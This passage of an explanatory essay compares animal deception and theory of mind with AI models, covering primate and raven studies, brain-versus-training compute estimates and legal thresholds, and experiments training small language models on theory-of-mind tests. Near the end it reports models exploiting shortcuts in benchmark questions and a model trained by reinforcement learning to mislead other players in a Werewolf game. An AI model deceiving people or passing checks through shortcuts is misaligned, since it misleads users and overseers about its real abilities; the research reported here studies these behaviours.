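They can persist if deception works less well as it becomes more common, for instance because cooperators learn to recognise it. McNally and Jackson's simplest version sets *q* to one minus the share of deceivers. A rare deceiver then always succeeds, and spreads if hiding costs less than helping. When everyone deceives, deception always fails, and a rare cooperator does better than the deceivers if *cs* is less than *d*. (The paper prints this inequality reversed.) If hiding costs 0.2, the population settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers, each gaining about 0.56 per round,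 little more than half what everybody gained before deceivers appeared.

This model does not include brain size. A larger brain could raise *q* by making deception more convincing, but it would also help cooperators detect the deception, and the energy it uses would have to count towards *d*. The model predicts that the rate of deception depends on how much cooperation there is to exploit and how good others are at spotting cheats. A species could therefore deceive rarely because it has little to gain, whatever the size of its brain. This is a reason to distrust any attempt to infer ability from records of deception, including Byrne and Corp's.

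### A hiding game for seven species

An experiment can give every species the same opportunity. In *Reading wild minds* (2017), Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues had 39 animals of seven primate species, from lemurs to chimpanzees, play a game with a familiar keeper. The keeper hid a piece of fruit in one hand, and the animal got it by choosing that hand. Each session had 60 rounds, and a computer program determined which hand the keeper used.

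The first of three programs used one hand 65% of the time and ignored what the animal did. The second kept track of how often the animal had recently chosen each hand and put the fruit in the one it expected the animal not to choose. The third assumed that the animal was trying to predict the keeper in the same way, and worked out its next choice from that assumption. In an earlier study, human adults had beaten all three.

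The other primates beat the first program and lost to the second and third. Scores alone are not enough to determine how the animals were playing, so Devaine and colleagues compared each animal's sequence of choices with ten models of how a player might learn. In four of them, which include repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss, the player makes no use of the opponent's intentions. In the other six, the player treats the opponent as someone who responds to the player. From this comparison, they estimated that the probability of a species playing in a way compatible with theory of mind ranged from 0.25 in mangabeys, a kind of monkey, to 0.81 in chimpanzees.

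That probability rose with brain volume (correlation 0.75) and was unrelated to the size of the groups each species lives in (−0.22). But species with larger brains won less often. Devaine and colleagues attribute this to the animals' relationship with the keeper, who feeds them every day. An ape that thinks the keeper is trying to give it the fruit should keep choosing the same hand, to make itself easy to predict. The second and third programs exploited that habit. If this explanation is right, the apes were using a more sophisticated approach but were mistaken about what the keeper wanted.

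The result is weaker than the abstract suggests. The reported significance of the correlation (p = 0.03) matches a one-sided test, which counts only a positive relationship. With seven species, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to pass the more usual two-sided test, so this one is right at the threshold. Brain volume was only marginally better than group size as a predictor (p = 0.07). Orangutans have brains as large as chimpanzees', but their probability was 0.51, about even between the two families of models, even after excluding one animal that showed signs of Down syndrome.

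Dividing the seven species by brain size also separates the apes from the others. Apes share many traits besides large brains, such as long childhoods, so the comparison rests largely on one difference between two branches of the family tree. After a correction for ancestry, the correlation was still just significant, again on a one-sided test.

The label "compatible with theory of mind" is also generous. The model that best fitted the larger-brained species was influence learning, in which the player adjusts its estimate of how the other player will respond to its choices, without attributing any beliefs to them. Devaine and colleagues call this a precursor of theory of mind, but it could equally be a capable form of behaviour-reading. Most human adults in their earlier study went much further, reasoning about what the opponent thought they were thinking.

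### Small brains with good scores

Group size and brain size are not correlated among lemurs, so lemurs can help separate the effects of the two. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) let 60 lemurs, ten from each of six species, steal food from one of two people, only one of whom could see the food. The lemurs stole from the person who could not see it in 67.5% of trials when that person had turned away, and in 62.1% when that person was looking to the side. When the two people differed only in whether a headband covered their eyes or their mouth, the lemurs chose at random. They seem to have relied on which way a person was facing rather than on whether the person could see.

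Species that live in larger groups did better. Ring-tailed lemurs, which live in groups of about 16, avoided the watched food 75% of the time. Ruffed lemurs, which have larger brains but live in groups of about five, avoided it 48% of the time. Across the six species, brain size did not predict the score. Group size did not predict success on a separate test of self-control, which suggests that group life improves social skills in particular. But ring-tailed lemurs account for much of the group-size effect, which remained significant without them only when the person's back was turned.

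Broader comparisons use the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that Esther Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007. Ten tasks are about objects, such as tracking hidden food as cups change places, and six are social, such as following a person's gaze or finding food by noticing which cup a person is trying to open. Chimpanzees did as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children on the object tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones.

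If brain size drove social skill, apes should also beat monkeys on the social tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five baboons. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on some tasks involving space and tools but on none of the social ones, although their brains are almost six times as large. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, gave the same battery to three species of lemur. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the object tasks but equally well on the social tasks. One of the species, the grey mouse lemur, lives mostly alone and has a brain of 1.6 cubic centimetres, about 1/230 the size of a chimpanzee's.

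Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for beaks and tested eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. By four months the birds already had the skills the battery measures. Their results resembled those of adult chimpanzees and orangutans in every group of tasks except the spatial ones. One raven dropped out during the second round, so the later comparisons include only seven birds. The people who had raised the ravens also tested them.

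These results don't fit the ranking by brain size, but they may reflect the tests as much as the animals' abilities. The lemurs had an equal score on the social tasks despite some poor results. No lemur solved the social learning task, which Fichtel and colleagues then left out of the comparison, and none of the three species followed a person's gaze more often than lemurs look up anyway. They chose the cup a person was trying to open 71 to 84% of the time, but an animal can do that by going wherever the person's hands have been.

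The battery's "theory of mind" section contains only that task and gaze following, and Pika and colleagues warn that following a gaze does not amount to theory of mind. Schmitt and colleagues add that Herrmann's team designed the battery to detect skills that are special to humans. It may therefore understate differences among other species, because species that all do badly on a test will get similar scores even if their brains differ.

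### Weighing size against social life

Within a lineage, brain size helps explain differences between species, most clearly in general ability. Larger-brained birds have more self-control than smaller-brained ones, and apes are better than lemurs at tasks about objects. Faster learning and better self-control would help any deceiver, as they help the children in the cup game. A direct link between brain size and deception is less certain, because it appears in one analysis of the field records but not in another that uses different species and variables.

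The case for social pressure has a different weakness, because each study supports a different kind of pressure. Group size mattered among lemurs but not in Byrne and Corp's 18 species or in the hiding game, and in the 24-species analysis cooperation mattered instead. Fichtel and colleagues also describe a study of four closely related macaques, in which the more tolerant species did better on one social task and on self-control. Any of these might be right, since living in a large herd of strangers may be less demanding than living with a few partners for years. But researchers who can choose among several measures of social life are more likely to find one that fits by chance. McNally and Jackson's model gives the best reason to expect an effect, but it concerns how often deception benefits the deceiver, not how much brain it requires.

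The data cannot support a finer division between the two. The field records are anecdotes from observers looking for cleverness, and the experiments compare about half a dozen species with five to ten animals each, so one gifted or sick animal can shift a species' average. These comparisons cannot show the smallest brain that suffices for theory of mind, because none of the tests isolates that ability. The neuron counts are more reliable. If the peephole result holds up, an animal with 1.2 billion pallial neurons, fewer than a macaque has, can take account of a rival it cannot see.

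## How does a child's or a raven's brain compare in size with an AI model?

Researchers compare brains with AI models by converting synapses into parameters and years of brain activity into FLOP. Both conversions rest on disputed assumptions, and the FLOP estimates could easily be a hundred times too high or too low. The comparison is still useful, because even a fairly high FLOP estimate for a four-year-old child is below the training compute of some models already released.

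### Synapses and parameters

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found that most estimates put the human brain at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. A raven has 2.6% as many neurons as a human. If each has as many synapses as a human neuron, a raven has between 2.6 trillion and 26 trillion synapses.

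Llama 3 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. A raven would then have 6 to 60 times as many synapses as Llama has parameters, and a person 250 to 2,500 times as many.

Two differences suggest, however, that a parameter counts for more than a synapse. Developers typically store a parameter as a 16-bit number, while Carlsmith cites estimates of a quarter of a bit to about five bits for the strength of a synapse. Llama also uses every parameter for each word-fragment it processes, while a synapse may receive a signal only once every few seconds.

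A brain's wiring shifts the comparison in the other direction. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that specifying a connection's target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹), so the pattern of connections probably holds more information than their strengths. In most artificial networks, the designers fix the pattern and training changes only the strengths. Nobody knows how to combine these differences into a single conversion rate between synapses and parameters, so synapse count is a weak basis for comparison.

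### How much arithmetic does a brain do?

Carlsmith's main method is to count signals. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses. Firing uses a lot of energy, which limits how often neurons can do it, and Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reaching synapses per second

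In the simplest model, each of these spikes adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one addition, or one FLOP. Real synapses may do more. Their effect rises and fades over time, and one researcher allows 40 FLOP per spike to capture this. A full model would also have to include the neuron's response to all its inputs and the changes that occur during learning. Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, and the upper end allows about a hundred operations per spike. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the human brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

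Other estimates are much higher. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Most attendees at a workshop on simulating whole brains, held before 2009, thought the necessary level of detail would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP per second, though they were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Simulating single molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP per second. The highest of these figures are probably more than is necessary, because the brain runs on about 20 watts, which by one calculation is enough for at most about 10²² irreversible operations per second.

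Biologists understand even very small nervous systems poorly. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith therefore presents his figures as rough calculations.

Carlsmith also estimates how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum needed. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to span the river, though a better engineer might need fewer. His estimate also assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create.

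### Four years of a child and one year of a raven

Four years last about 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds. At Carlsmith's central rate, a child's brain has done this much arithmetic by its fourth birthday:

1.3 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

His range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives a total between about 10²¹ and 10²⁵. The calculation uses the rate of an adult brain, but a young child's brain is not much smaller, so correcting for size would change the total very little compared with the width of this range.

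The simplest assumption for the raven is that each of its neurons does as much arithmetic as a human neuron. A raven has 2.2 billion neurons and a human has 86 billion, so the raven's brain would perform about 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Over the 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds of its first year, this comes to about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 10²¹, with a range from about 10¹⁹ to 10²³.

The assumption about neurons may be wrong, because a raven's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than a human's. Scaling by the number of neurons in the pallium instead (1.2 billion in ravens, 16 billion in humans) triples the raven's total. Nearly all the ravens in the peephole experiment were also in their second year, which raises the total by up to another factor of two. A better central estimate for those birds might be several times 10²¹.

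These totals count the whole brain's activity, not only the part used for theory of mind, and they treat all of it as training. In an AI model, training and use are separate, and training takes far more arithmetic than a single use. One image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A child's brain learns while it works, and researchers don't know how much of its activity contributes to learning.

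### Released models and legal thresholds

The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that training Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. This is about 290 times the child's central figure and about 47,000 times the raven's. Developers of the leading proprietary models have not published their figures, so outsiders have to estimate them.

Legislators use training compute as a rough sign of how capable a model is. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of July 2026. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, so its developer must test it for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. The EU also uses a threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.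 California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

| Brain, model or threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Raven, first year | about 10²¹ (10¹⁹ to 10²³) |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| Child, first four years | about 10²³ (10²¹ to 10²⁵) |
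| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B, training | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ |

The child's central figure is about 1/77 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/770 of California's. If a brain needs at least 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, as attendees of the brain-simulation workshop thought, the child's figure rises to at least 10²⁶, above both thresholds. The comparison would then be much weaker, so it depends heavily on Carlsmith's range.

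Neither law caps training compute. Crossing a threshold brings duties, and a developer in the EU can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model lacks the capabilities to pose one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months, and reported that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and governments had asked for one. The Californian legislature recognised that models below its threshold may become dangerous. It found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, according to the text of the law reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

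### How much of the training did evolution do?

The main objection to the comparison is that natural selection has shaped the brain a child is born with over hundreds of millions of years, while an AI model usually starts from random numbers. If most of a child's training happened through evolution, 10²³ FLOP covers only the last stage, and a developer who starts from random numbers would need far more.

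Zador gives a strong reason to take the objection seriously, arguing that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of training, in which the reward is the number of offspring, and learning within one lifetime as an inner loop. Training an AI model has to do the work of both. Theory of mind may also have innate foundations, since monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and by age three a child's brain has a distinct network that responds to other people's thoughts.

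In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation evolution contributed. She was forecasting when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, one of her six reference points was the total computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. Her central estimate was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, 10¹⁸ times the child's figure. If a developer had to repeat all of that, no feasible amount of compute would be enough, and the computation in a child's first four years would not be useful for estimating a limit.

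Even 10⁴¹ may be too low for a full repeat of evolution. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, objects that Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Animals evolved in a whole world, and simulating one would take far more computing resources than storing text or running a simple video game. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the criticisms and works out an alternative estimate from thermodynamics.

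A child can inherit only a limited amount of this training, according to a calculation Zador published a year before Cotra's report. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, each storing up to two bits, so it holds less than one gigabyte. Listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses at 37 bits each would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't store a finished brain, only rules for building one, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which wires a grid of any size. One gigabyte would hold about 500 million AI model parameters at 16 bits each, roughly a thousandth of the number in Llama.

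This makes it implausible that children are born with much detailed knowledge about other people. But evolution may still have needed an enormous search to find a short set of rules that lets a child learn about minds from four years of family life, just as someone may have to try thousands of combinations to open a safe even though the right one is only a few digits long. The rules may even work better because they are short. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a 2024 paper that develops Zador's idea, found that squeezing an artificial network's connections through a much smaller description guides the network towards simple patterns that it can reuse in new circumstances.

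But AI developers don't have to repeat evolution's search. Most of the 10⁴¹ FLOP took place in animals such as worms and insects, under selection for many things besides social skill. Natural selection also gives less detailed feedback than AI training, because each animal produces a single result, its number of offspring, whereas training adjusts every parameter repeatedly. Developers also design the network themselves and train language models on text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

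It seems reasonable to treat 10²³ FLOP as an estimate of the compute that learning takes from a good start. A developer without one would need more, by an unknown amount, and Cotra's other figures suggest how much more that might be. She also considered the computation a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second this is about 10²⁴ FLOP, but CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, reports that Cotra's median for this reference point was about 10²⁸ and that she gave it a weight of only 5%. Much of the difference is presumably an allowance for engineering, since, as CeSIA notes, things people build are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts. The same allowance would raise the child's figure to about 10²⁷, above California's threshold. However, Cotra was estimating the compute needed for AI that could transform the economy, which is much harder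 than a false-belief task such as predicting where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

### Words heard and words read

Children also learn from far less language than AI models do. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, or 5 to 50 million in four years. Llama's training compute corresponds to about 16 trillion word fragments, assuming six operations per parameter for each fragment. That is at least 300,000 times the number of words the child hears.

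A child's brain does about a thousand times as much arithmetic for each word it hears as Llama's training did for each fragment of text. A child who hears 50 million words in four years hears one every 2.5 seconds on average, including sleep. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in that time, while Llama's training used about 2.4 × 10¹² per fragment. Most of the child's arithmetic has nothing to do with words, because the child is also looking, listening and moving.

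Frank considers three explanations for the gap in data. Evolution may have given children a head start. Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Finally, they take part in conversations, often with adults who simplify their speech, while a model mostly reads text that nobody addressed to it. Frank adds that part of the gap may come from testing children on simpler tasks. Late-signing deaf children have the same evolved brains as other children and see the same world, but they do worse on false-belief tasks, which suggests that conversation matters for theory of mind in particular.

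Training a model on what children hear doesn't close the gap. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on 2.8 million word fragments transcribed from videos recorded from the viewpoint of children in 20 English-speaking families. One model, with 124 million parameters, chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 67% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. On a test of basic knowledge of the world, which includes social situations, it scored 50.1%. The transcripts amount to only about three months of speech in a very talkative home, so the result doesn't show what four years of speech would teach. Feng and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that child-directed speech may teach models less than a mixture of speech and other texts, so children's advantage probably doesn't come from the words alone.

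This complicates the comparison of compute, because one pass through those transcripts takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, some 60 million times less than a child's brain performs in four years. A language model trained with 10²³ FLOP therefore processes far more words than a child hears, with less computation per word.

### What follows for a limit on compute

Some advocates of slower AI development want governments to cap training compute. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, then by Carlsmith's central estimate a child's brain would do about an eighth of the permitted computation by the age at which most children pass the false-belief task, and a raven's brain would do less than a hundredth by the age of the birds in the peephole test. We therefore couldn't conclude that a model under the cap was too small to have theory of mind. Only a cap near 10²¹ FLOP would limit a developer to about the computation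 a raven's brain does in a year, and a model with one billion parameters could then train on no more than about 170 billion fragments of text.

Running a finished system would also take little hardware. According to Carlsmith, a chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020 can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Matching the computation of a raven's brain would take a quarter of one such chip, and matching a human brain would take ten, though he warns that a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough connections.

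The figures also don't show that a developer under the cap would succeed, because nobody can learn from the biology alone how to give a model the starting point and experience of a child or a raven. Finding out whether ordinary training can do this would take experiments on small models.

A developer working under a training cap could start with a model that someone else trained before the cap. The earlier training would then play the role that evolution plays for a child. Regulators have partly anticipated this. California adds the compute of fine-tuning to that of the original run, and under the EU's guidelines a smaller variant of a large general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge. A cap without such a rule would limit only the last stage of training.

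The figures are weakest as evidence about how broadly a capped system could act. Ravens take account of what rivals can see mainly when hiding or stealing food. A four-year-old can mislead an adult about a sticker but often gives the lie away when asked a follow-up question. An adult has had perhaps ten times as much brain activity as a four-year-old and can deceive people on any subject for years. Most of what the adult has gained since age four is knowledge of the world and of other people, which a model may gain at a very different rate per FLOP.

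## Can training alone give a small AI model a theory of mind?

Comparing released AI models cannot show whether their abilities come from size or from training. GPT-4 can carry out simple deceptive strategies that the older GPT-3 could not, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is still unclear whether the cause is GPT-4's size, its larger amount of training text or newer training methods. Researchers can better separate the effects of size and training by keeping a model small and changing only its training, much as the training studies of three-year-olds changed the children's experience. Such training greatly raises small models' scores on theory-of-mind tests. Much of the rise seems to come from patterns in the test questions, though some newer results suggest that better training material teaches something more general.

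After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers can train it further on one task. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model questions with correct answers and adjust its parameters to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers of its own, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

### High scores after 3,200 questions

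In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. The smallest has half a billion parameters, about 1/800 as many as Llama 3 405B. They used 3,200 training questions about computer-generated stories, most of them in the style of a test called Hi-ToM. In these stories, five characters enter rooms, move objects between containers and leave. A first-order question asks where one character thinks an object is, as in the Sally and Anne story. A third-order question asks where Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks it is.

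The models trained on questions up to the third order. The table shows the percentage they then got right on 600 fourth-order questions.

| Parameters | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 86 | 88 |
| 1.5 billion | 25 | 89 | 86 |
| 3 billion | 28 | 88 | 93 |
| 7 billion | 29 | 83 | 94 |
| 7 billion (version for long texts) | 18 | 95 | 94 |

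GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 46%. Gains were smaller on ToMi, a set of Sally-and-Anne-style stories that Lu and colleagues left out of the training. Reinforcement learning raised the three-billion-parameter model's ToMi score from 48% to 80%, and the smallest model's from 29% to 54%.

The table shows little difference in scores between model sizes, but the smaller models stopped explaining their answers during reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter, while its score on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 41% to 79%. The two smallest models often repeated the final answer in place of reasoning. The seven-billion-parameter model for long texts still tracked, step by step, who had seen what.

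To test whether this written reasoning contained anything useful, Lu and colleagues removed its concluding sentence and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 31% to 77% with the seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning, and to 56% with the three-billion-parameter model's. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can probably pass these tests without working through anyone's beliefs. Short answers alone are weak evidence for this, because a model can compute things it does not write down, just as an adult can predict where Maxi will look without explaining why. Stronger evidence comes from how the models perform when the questions change.

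### When harder questions become easier

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three sets of questions: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM (stories that a search program makes deliberately difficult) and FANToM (conversations that people join and leave). They trained a separate copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of these sets, using 900 questions from each set included.

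Each copy improved greatly on the kinds of question it had practised. On FANToM, for example, accuracy rose from 27% to more than 90%. But on OpenToM, which none of the copies had practised, all seven scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model. The gains also mostly failed to carry over to a different question format. Copies that had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about FANToM conversations were hardly better than the untrained model at listing which characters in such conversations knew a fact.

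Sarangi and Salam infer from the model's Hi-ToM scores that it was exploiting patterns in the data. Before training, the model did worse on longer chains of belief, scoring 66% on first-order questions and 34% on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73%, 78% and 87% on those, and 94% on the fourth order, which was not in its training. A copy trained only on fourth-order questions fell to 35% on first-order ones. A model that had learned to reason about beliefs should not do better as the chain grows, or get worse at first-order questions after training on fourth-order ones.

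*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) later identified a rule that would produce this result. The answer to a Hi-ToM question is nearly always the place where the object was when the outermost person in the chain left the scene. Choosing that place gives the right answer to 95% of all the questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. For Sally, this amounts to Perner's behavioural rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Hi-ToM is flawed because the same rule works for a chain of four people while ignoring what three of them know. This is the behaviour-reading problem again, except that researchers can run the rule on its own and measure how often it is right.

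Zhong and colleagues checked eight popular question sets for shortcuts. They asked an advanced language model to suggest some, and flagged a set if a shortcut beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points or if surface features, such as the length of an answer, gave the answer away. They flagged four of the eight, including every set that Lu and colleagues used and all three that Sarangi and Salam trained on. Lu's high scores are therefore poor evidence of theory of mind. Sarangi and Salam's negative result is also less general than their title suggests, because a model that practises on flawed questions may learn only to exploit the flaws.

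### Training on cleaner questions

Zhong and colleagues then trained models on OpenToM, which had passed their check. Reinforcement learning that rewarded written reasoning raised the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 41% to 83%, and the seven-billion-parameter model from 46% to 89%. Training therefore added more than 40 points at either size, while the larger model scored five or six points higher than the smaller one, both before and after training.

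The improvement carried over to some new questions. After reinforcement learning on first-order questions only, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 74% on second-order ones, compared with 46% before training and 65% after supervised fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues also changed a few words in the stories, such as "like" to "dislike", to reverse the correct answer. With reinforcement learning, accuracy was 89% on the original stories and 81% on the changed ones. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 83% to 66%.

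This is the best evidence that training can teach a small model more than a shortcut, but the gains carried over only weakly to other tests. On a different set of conversations, the model trained on OpenToM improved only from 67.5% to 70.4%. It improved more on ExploreToM, from 62% to 71%, but that is one of the flawed sets. The check also finds only shortcuts that a language model thinks of, which Zhong and colleagues estimate to be about 80% of the simple ones.

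### Familiar stories with a twist

Changing a story is a good test for a learned rule, as the transparent barrier was for chimpanzees. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 failed false-belief stories after trivial changes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the same principles, since Ullman's might have been in newer models' training data. They tested several reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. These models are much larger than the small Qwen models, but one of them, Claude, lets users switch the reasoning off, so its results with and without reasoning can be compared at the same size.

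Claude earned 10 of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model find answers it could already reach more reliably, but does not give it a new kind of theory of mind. This is plausible, but 14 questions are very few. Claude has also had the same training when its reasoning is switched off, so comparing the two modes does not show what the training added.

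No model solved two of the changes, in which the character can see the object on returning. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. Adu should see it as soon as he comes in. Claude's reasoning called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. The models may equally have matched the story to a familiar type and given its usual answer. (Newer models have since replaced these, and may do better.)

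Results that de Haan and colleagues reprint from an earlier study point to the same habit. On reworded Sally-and-Anne stories, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview correctly answered every false-belief question, but only 36% of the questions in which the character was not mistaken. GPT-4o correctly answered 39% of the false-belief questions and 81% of the others. A system that always answered as if the character were mistaken would score very well on a test made up only of false beliefs, so each false-belief story should be paired with one in which the character knows the truth.

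### Is there a size below which training fails?

The models trained in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) cover a wider range of sizes. Before answering, each model had to write an if-then rule linking what a character believes to what she will do. In a story about a barista called Noor, for example, the rule might be that if Noor thinks there is oat milk in the pitcher, she will make the latte with it. The table gives the percentage correct on OpenToM questions about where an object is.

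| Parameters | Untrained | Supervised, answers only | Reinforcement learning with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 53 | 66 | 54 |
| 1.5 billion | 48 | 69 | 54 |
| 3 billion | 54 | 82 | 90 |
| 7 billion | 47 | 83 | 91 |
| 14 billion | 59 | 92 | 93 |

The apparent threshold between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters in the last column applies to one particular training method, since supervised training on the answers raised the two smallest models' scores by 13 and 21 points. Results also vary between studies. After reinforcement learning, the half-billion-parameter model scored 71% on Hi-ToM in Lu's experiment and 16% in Oh's. The two teams used different prompts and training material, and the model's scores before training also differed (30% and 2%). A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence that it is too small, just as the chimpanzees' failure on the begging task was weak evidence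 about their abilities.

There is one sign of a real size effect. When Oh and colleagues gave the models' rules to GPT-4o-mini, rules from models with three billion parameters or more generally improved its answers, while rules from smaller models made them worse. Lu and colleagues had also found that larger models wrote more useful reasoning. Writing explanations that another model can use may take more capacity than answering correctly.

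### Games that reward misleading others

Hidden-role games come closer to deception. In Among Us, "crewmates" try to identify an "imposter" who is killing them. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to play the crewmates. They rewarded it for identifying the imposter and for sending messages that shifted other crewmates' suspicions towards the right player. The trained model won twice as often as one given ordinary reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times its size. In this game training clearly mattered more than size, but the researchers trained the model to play an honest role.

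Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models to mislead. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the others vote for somebody else. The model playing the Minion chose an innocent player as its target, and its reward depended on how many of the others voted for that player instead of the Werewolf.

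The share of votes going to the target rose for all five models, but the gains did not follow model size. The share rose by 28.7% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 11.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and only 3.2% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Four repeat runs with the smaller Qwen2.5 all improved, by between 7% and 26%. Rewarding a model only for winning was much less reliable. In ordinary Werewolf, the average reward for a model trained this way climbed to 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38.

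The trained Minion meets the definition of functional deception, and it fits its accusations to the conversation, which the 33-parameter robots could not have done. Strategic deception is harder to establish because the reward was based on votes, not beliefs, so the model may have learned which phrases make other players follow it. Those players were also fixed models that never learned to resist, like the adult in the cup game who always believes the child. Zhang and colleagues label a curve from another experiment as a placeholder for an unfinished run, so some of their figures may change.

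### Who wrote the training text?

Unlike the simulated robots, all of these small models had processed a huge amount of text by people who constantly describe what others want, suspect and get wrong before researchers tested their theory of mind. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a half-billion-parameter model could process 33 trillion word fragments, twice as many as Llama 3 405B, before its training compute reached 10²³ FLOP, the central estimate for the child. But training compute doesn't include the computation in the brains of the people who wrote the text. A child also learns from people who already understand minds, so the comparison with children still has some value. However, a small model's success shows how much computation is enough to learn the ability from others, not how much it takes to develop it from nothing.

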